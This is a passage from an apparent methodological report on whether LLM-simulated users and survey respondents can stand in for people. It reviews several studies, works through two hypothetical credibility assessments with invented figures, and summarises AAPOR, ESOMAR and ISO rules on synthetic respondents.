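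Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested software that learns a person's writing style from their edits. In the simulation, GPT-4o summarized an article and also played the user, who revised the summary for an audience such as young children. The software then used the revision to improve the next summary. One method put recent pairs of original and revised summaries in the prompt, and the other kept a list of inferred preferences. After just one revision, both did better than a version that learned nothing.

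Gröner and Chiou then ran a similar experiment with people and analyzed the results of 30 of the 76 they recruited. The method that used earlier pairs did not significantly improve the summaries. The method that used a list of preferences did improve them, but only eight people had used it, and they mostly just deleted sentences. Gröner and Chiou therefore doubted this result and concluded that neither method was worth the computation it required, the opposite of what the simulation suggested.

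They attribute the mismatch to GPT-4o's edits, which were easier to learn from because they were more extreme and more consistent than people's. Its revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. The results for managers also suggest a shared bias. Learning brought little benefit there, apparently because GPT-4o's first drafts already matched its simulation of what managers want.

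The study had 8 to 13 people per method, too few to show that the methods are useless. The researchers also excluded 16 people who left the first summary unchanged, some of whom may have liked it. The difference in how people and GPT-4o edit is better supported than the conclusion about the software. Gröner and Chiou present the mismatch as a cautionary case and not as grounds for rejecting simulation, since fatigue and minimal effort also distort results from people. They also found the simulation useful for planning. Its results plateaued early, so they gave each person 10 summaries instead of 20.

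### Are pretrained models better at playing users?

Many of these faults resemble the politeness, completeness and reluctance to start arguments that developers train into assistants. Kang, who prefers pretrained models for simulation, argues that an assistant asked to play a user produces only an assistant's idea of a user.

To test this, Kang compared seven pretrained (base) models with their assistant versions on five collections of conversations, including Reddit threads and chats with AI. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. On people's Reddit messages, a Mistral base model scored 10.7 and its assistant version 13.4. For Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, the base model scored 13.3 and the assistant version 86.

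This test favors base models because pretraining minimizes the same quantity. A second test, closer to actual use, gave each user a private list of wishes for a travel-planning task. People mentioned 0.9 of them per message on average, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and assistants 2.8 to 6.6. In one example, the planner opened by asking how the user was. The person and the base model said they were fine, while the assistant asked for places with outdoor seating that were safe during the COVID pandemic. An AI planner tested with that assistant as the user would not have to find out what the user wants.

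The evidence on the structure of conversations is less clear. Kang compared the order in which people and models do things such as asking for information or giving it. Base models were usually closer to people, but the assistant version of Qwen2.5 did at least as well as its base version. The best results came from having the base model write several candidate replies and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. This suggests that assistant training has some value for simulating users if the assistant model chooses replies instead of writing them.

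Zhou and colleagues' results also complicate the argument. Four of their 31 simulators were models that developers had fine-tuned to imitate users or to sound human, and these scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. A general assistant of similar size, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, scored 69.5. This shows that training a model on human-like conversation doesn't guarantee a better simulated customer, but it doesn't refute Kang, because the specialized models are not plain base models. Kang's tests also had models write the next message in existing conversations, whereas a simulated customer has to pursue a goal from start to finish.

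A developer could answer the question for a particular test by running both kinds of model against the same agent and comparing the success rates with those of human users.

### Consultation is more than data collection

A developer with a simulator that reproduced public opinion exactly could ask a simulated public, instead of real people, how an assistant should respond to users in distress. Agnew and colleagues object to this substitution in *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024). According to Fell's summary in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), their concern is that simulating people instead of engaging with them can create an illusion of involvement while silencing the people the decision affects.

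The objection would hold even if the simulation were accurate. People in a consultation can reject the question, raise a different one, or learn about a plan early enough to oppose it, and a simulation gives them no chance to do so. A developer that relied on simulated users to choose topics would also probably miss some of the most divisive ones, which in PRISM-X came up only in people's conversations.

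One option is to let people help build and correct the simulations that represent them. Fell tried this with 12 people in the UK, simulating their preferences about household energy. GPT-5 wrote a description of each person from their survey answers. In an interview, each participant corrected the description, answered test questions, and compared their answers with those of their simulated counterpart, called a preference agent. Where the answers differed, the participant helped refine the agent. Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

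Fell also put new scenarios to the participants and their agents separately. Their answers matched well where most people agreed with one another and poorly where people were divided. The agents never chose "neither", though people sometimes did. When asked about slowing electric car charging at times of low renewable generation, every agent that took the opposite side from its participant was in favor. People worried about needing the car urgently, while the agents gave more weight to the electricity grid.

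Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants saw the agent improve on a few questions but never saw its answers to the new ones, so in engineering terms they judged a model by its calibration data. They may also have valued the agent more because they helped build it, or accepted vague statements as personal insights, as people do with horoscopes.

Some participants also adopted their agent's view after reading it. This makes the comparison harder to interpret. Few people have settled opinions about energy tariffs, so a later disagreement may mean that the person changed their mind. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common any of this is, but the study shows why a participant's approval of their own agent is weak evidence for a consultation. Each participant saw only one agent, so none of them could notice that the agents leaned the same way. An energy company that polled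 the agents would have overestimated support for slower charging, and the result would have appeared to have the participants' backing.

Fell suggests limiting agents to decisions on which they have been shown to match their owners, and presenting them as well-informed advisers instead of replicas. The participants mostly wanted an agent to advise them and act only with their permission.

A common reply to the participation objection is that simulations can add to human input without replacing it. Fell cites Salminen and colleagues (2025) for this view, and Kang takes the same position. Simulation also lets developers test how an assistant responds to a suicidal user without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad answer. But in PRISM-X, simulated conversations lost the most variety on emotional wellbeing. Simulated users can reveal some dangerous answers, but they can't establish that the assistant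 is safe for the range of people who will use it.

The reply is sound only if people can still change the outcome. If simulated users have already rejected most of the possible rules for an assistant, people can only choose among the rest. Participants would have a chance to overrule the simulation if they could propose their own rules and see some of the rejected ones.

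## What would a full credibility assessment look like for a specific use?

In a full assessment, assessors name one decision, set in advance how accurate the simulation must be for it, test the simulation, and judge its credibility for that use alone. The amount of work depends on the decision, as illustrated here by two hypothetical cases with invented figures. In the first, a city's housing department pilots a 40-question survey on simulated tenants before sending it to 3,000 real ones. In the second, a health ministry uses simulated respondents to choose between two text messages during a flu outbreak.

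| | Questionnaire pilot | Choice of message |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which questions need changing before tenants receive them? | Which message, A or B, will get more people aged 65 and over vaccinated? |
| Context of use | 200 simulated tenants fill in the draft and explain their answers. Staff check each suspected fault, and 12 real tenants then answer the draft aloud to an interviewer. | Simulated people over 65 read A or B and say whether they would get vaccinated. The ministry sends the winner to 2 million people the next day. |
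| Model influence | Low | High, because there is no other evidence |
| Consequence of error | Low: a bad question wastes a few thousand dollars | High: tens of thousands of vaccinations |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Estimand | The share of the draft's faults that the pilot finds | The share vaccinated within eight weeks after B, minus the share after A |

### Acceptance criteria

The department and the ministry should write down what counts as good enough before they see any results, because almost any result can be made to look acceptable afterwards. The AI task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, gives the same advice. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers fix their measures and thresholds before using the tool for real, and test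 predictions on people from the target population. It sets no thresholds, since these depend on the task.

Every criterion needs a baseline, chosen from the cheapest methods that could do the same job. For the questionnaire, these include a script that clicks answers at random. For the messages, they include the ministry's own staff and a language model that forecasts the result without simulating anybody. Chen and colleagues turned their benchmark into a procedure for teams to run before deployment. Teams compare simulated users with predictors that use no language model, report individual and overall accuracy separately, count invalid replies, and work out how errors would affect the decision.

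The FDA lets a device manufacturer argue that its evidence is sufficient even if it missed some of its goals. This is reasonable, but the argument is useful only if the original goals are on record.

### The questionnaire pilot

The housing department plants 20 faults in an old questionnaire that works well. Ten are routing faults, such as asking tenants who reported no repairs how long the repair took. Ten are wording faults, such as "Is your home warm and dry?", which asks two things at once. The department also has notes from last year's interviews, in which tenants misunderstood eight questions.

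| What the pilot should do | Baseline | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find planted routing faults | Script clicking at random: 10 of 10 | At least 9, and no fewer than the script | 8 of 10, not met |
| Find planted wording faults | Same model asked to list faults, without personas: 6 of 10 | At least 7, and more than the baseline | 8 of 10, met |
| Find last year's misunderstandings | Staff review: 3 of 8 | At least 4 | 2 of 8, not met |
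| Estimate completion time | Word count divided by reading speed: 3 minutes off | Within 2 minutes of the typical tenant | 5 minutes off, not met |

These results would be plausible. Simulated tenants give sensible answers, so they rarely take the unusual paths through a questionnaire where routing faults go unnoticed, while a script that answers at random soon takes all of them. Simulated tenants are also unlikely to reveal misunderstandings. Some real tenants thought "rent" included their heating charge, but a language model's training data covers enough housing law for it to distinguish the two.

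The verdict is "adequate for a narrower use". The department can use simulated tenants to find badly worded questions, but it should use the script to check the routing. It still needs the 12 interviews and should time them.

The evidence for the narrower use is thin. With 8 of 10 faults found, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%, and the lead over the baseline could be due to chance. This evidence is acceptable because staff check every suspected fault and the interviews follow. If the department dropped the interviews, the model's influence would rise, and ten planted faults would no longer be enough.

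Staff must also check that the simulation doesn't make the questionnaire worse. Rothschild and colleagues warn that relying heavily on simulated respondents can pull question wording towards what the model predicts instead of what real people understand. Using the 200 simulated answers to forecast tenants' opinions would go beyond the tested use.

### The choice of message

Message A is a plain reminder that the ministry has sent for three winters. Message B is new and mentions protecting grandchildren. The ministry has records of 40 pairs of earlier messages. For each pair, it randomly split a very large list in half, sent one message to each half, and recorded the vaccinations that followed. Nobody published these results, so the language model can't have learned them in training.

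The staff run the simulation on all 40 pairs and on the new one.

| Evidence | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Personas match health survey data on past vaccination, income and living alone | Within 5 points on each | Within 3 points, met |
| B's lead survives 20 paraphrases of each message and a second model | Same winner, significant in a test that treats each paraphrase as one observation | B wins in both models, met |
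| Simulation picks the better message in past pairs | At least 30 of 40, and more than both baselines | 24 of 40, against 23 for staff and 26 for the direct forecast, not met |
| Likely range for B's real advantage | Excludes a loss of more than 0.5 points | −1.3 to +2.5 points, not met |

The simulation passes every check that doesn't involve people's behavior. It consistently picks B, but its past picks have been only slightly better than coin tosses. It picked the better message in 24 of 40 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 13% of the time.

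The last row comes from the same 40 pairs. In the simulation, B leads by 6 points in the share of people who say they would get vaccinated. In the past pairs, each simulated point corresponded to only 0.1 points in real vaccinations, so the forecast for B is a gain of 0.6 points. Forecasts made this way had a typical error of 0.95 points, which gives:

0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.95 = −1.3 to +2.5 points

At the lower end, switching to B would result in about 25,000 fewer vaccinations among 2 million people. This evidence alone is not adequate for choosing the message.

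To meet the last criterion with the same forecast, the typical error would have to be at most 0.56 points. If the real differences between past messages had a standard deviation of 1 point, reaching that error would require a correlation of about 0.83 between simulated and real differences. The comparison with 70 experiments found a correlation of 0.85, but that was for opinions, and across treatments far more varied than two reminders about the same vaccine.

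If the forecast errors follow a bell curve, B has about a 74% chance of beating A, and the two messages cost the same to send. The ministry should therefore send B if it has no other option and no reason to prefer A, but it should not present the simulation as evidence that B works. Neither condition holds here, because A has a three-winter record and the ministry does have another option.

### When the assessment fails

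The housing department narrowed the use, whereas the ministry can lower the model's influence by testing both messages on real recipients. On the first morning it sends A to 20,000 people and B to another 20,000, both chosen at random, and counts the bookings that evening. If about 5% of people book that day, the measured difference in booking rates will be accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points either way. Everyone else gets the message that got more bookings the next day, as planned. Same-day bookings are a much closer measure of vaccinations after eight weeks than a simulated person's stated intention, though still an imperfect one.

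The simulation is then "adequate" for a smaller job, choosing which drafts to try. Suppose the ministry has six drafts and only has time to try two. The 40 pairs imply a correlation of 0.32 between simulated and real differences. At that correlation, the two drafts that the simulation ranks highest will on average do about 0.2 points better than two picked at random, or roughly 4,000 more vaccinations. If the simulation has no skill, the ministry has in effect picked two drafts at random, and the morning test is as sound as before.

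Collecting more human data helps only if the data are precise enough. Asking 1,000 people over 65 for their reactions, 500 per message, would give a standard error of about 3 points, which is far too large to detect a difference of 0.6 points. Records of what recipients did are the only affordable evidence here, because the ministry already has a list of 2 million people. For a survey estimate, a few hundred interviews may be enough to correct the simulated average.

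If none of this is possible, the ministry should drop the simulation and rely on its staff, who did about as well as the simulation on the past pairs. The direct forecast did slightly better than both, but a difference of two pairs in 40 means little.

### What to record, and when to test again

Another team should be able to repeat the assessment and see how the verdict came about. The record should contain:

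- the model's name and exact version, how the team accessed it, and the dates;
- the full prompts, including any standing instructions, and settings such as temperature;
- where the personas came from;
- the acceptance criteria, with the date on which the team fixed them;
- every configuration that the team tried, including those that failed, and the number of unusable replies;
- the number of real people behind each comparison, and how the team recruited them.

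Rothschild and colleagues urge journals to require a list of "enhanced" disclosures that covers most of this. Researchers who use a vendor's tool often cannot find out the model version or the instructions, in which case they should say what is unknown and why. The list does not include prompts that the researcher tried and abandoned, which is a serious omission.

Suppose a useless simulation has a 5% chance of meeting a criterion by luck. If a researcher tries 20 prompts and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Prompts for the same model tend to give related results, so the real figure is lower. But a reader who sees only the successful prompt would still mistake the lucky result for evidence of accuracy.

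A simulation needs a fresh test whenever the model version, prompt, population or subject changes. Rothschild and colleagues cite evidence that, within a year, language models went from always giving the middle answer for a demographic group to producing a spread of answers. They recommend rerunning a fixed set of reference cases periodically. The housing department would rerun the 20 planted faults, which takes little more than an hour. For the ministry, the verdict does not apply to a new version until that version has passed on the 40 pairs.

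Rerunning old cases costs almost nothing because the human results already exist. But the cases become less useful over time, since people's reactions may change after an outbreak and published results can end up in the model's training data. The ministry should therefore add new pairs from each campaign and keep some of them private.

### What professional bodies require

The professional rules from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern disclosing the use of simulated respondents. They don't define how accurate the simulation has to be.

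AAPOR's members adopted the most specific rules in June 2026. Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), only human beings count as participants or respondents. Researchers must identify AI-generated cases as such and should not use words like "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. When they release results, they must:

- state whether the sample was AI-generated, or a mixture of AI-generated data and people;
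- describe how they generated the responses;
- give the number of human responses;
- acknowledge the limitations of the AI tools;
- explain what the AI did, and at which steps people checked its output.

The terminology rule addresses an existing problem. 50+1 (2026), a website that aggregates polls, explained why it excludes "synthetic polls" with the example of a release based on AI agents from the company Aaru. The release looked like an ordinary poll, and only a note at the bottom stated that nobody had interviewed any people. Under the June code, calling the result a poll would be unacceptable even with that note. The code binds AAPOR's members, although AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow it.

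A researcher can satisfy the rule on human checks by disclosing that no information about them is available. NASA's standard has the same weakness. But AAPOR's members also promise to use only methods suited to the research question, and not to imply more confidence than the data justify. A member who replaced the ministry's trial with an untested simulation would struggle to keep that promise, even with full disclosure.

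Rothschild and colleagues offer a sample statement for a study with 500 simulated responses. It gives the date and the product, describes the intended population, and says that "a margin of error cannot be produced from synthetic responses". This is true of the usual margin of error, but Huang and colleagues' method can produce an interval from people's answers to similar questions. The sample statement opens with the number of AI respondents, although the report advises against stating it because the number is a poor guide to quality.

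The main rules for market research come from the International Chamber of Commerce and ESOMAR, a worldwide association of research professionals. Their revised code, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), defines a synthetic persona as a digital representation generated to mimic real people or groups, and reserves the word "individual" for human beings. Researchers remain responsible for their work whatever technology they use. Clients must make sure that their contractors know and follow the code, so a ministry that buys simulated respondents from a vendor shares the responsibility. According to *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*, an article in ESOMAR's magazine Research World, researchers must also disclose gaps in the research, the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and must tell the public if they used synthetic data.

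The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a new edition of its market research standard, ISO 20252, in 2026. Outside auditors check compliance, and more than 400 research agencies hold a certificate. The Insights Association is a US trade body whose subsidiary carries out such audits. Its announcement, *CIRQ Welcomes Newly Revised ISO 20252:2026 Standard*, lists new requirements for AI policies and monitoring. It describes these as applying across research practices and does not mention simulated respondents.

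Consent is a separate issue for digital twins and for simulations built on old survey data. The Insights Association, a trade body, advises in *Code in Action* that using participants' answers to build synthetic models may be a material change from the purpose they agreed to. A company with years of panel data may therefore need new permission before building digital twins of its panel members.

### When an assessment pays for itself

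The ministry could test its simulation only because it already had 40 pairs of messages. It would make no sense to run 40 new trials to avoid one, or to survey 1,000 people to check a simulated survey that asks the same question.

Reuse changes the calculation. Let H be the cost of a study with people, V the cost of validating the simulation, and s the cost of one simulated study. Suppose that the company still runs a share f of its studies on people as well, to check that the simulation remains accurate. The simulation breaks even after n studies:

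n = V / (H × (1 − f) − s)

Suppose a company pays $5,000 for each human study of an advertisement and validates its simulation on 20 such studies, for $100,000. Each simulated study costs $100, and the company repeats one in five on people, so it saves an average of $3,900 per study ($5,000 − $100 − $1,000). It breaks even after about 26 studies. That takes about three months for a company that tests 100 advertisements a year, but more than five years for one that tests five, and by then it will have replaced the model several times.

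The formula makes the simulation look better than it is because it treats simulated results as being as good as human ones and leaves out the cost of choosing the wrong advertisement. It also assumes that the studies are similar enough for one validation to cover them all. For example, twenty tests of soft drink advertisements provide little evidence about how well the simulation works for insurance advertisements.

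The one-in-five check catches errors, and if the company chooses those studies at random, the check also gives an up-to-date measure of accuracy across all its studies. If the company checks only the results that look odd, it won't learn how often the plausible ones are wrong.

Savings are also likely to be smallest where simulation works best. Rothschild and colleagues note that online panels are still fairly cheap, and suspect that simulations are less accurate for populations that are harder to reach. A simulated sample of ordinary American adults may be fairly accurate, but it replaces a survey that costs a few dollars per person. Surveying recent refugees is much more expensive, but checking a simulation of them would require finding and interviewing refugees anyway.
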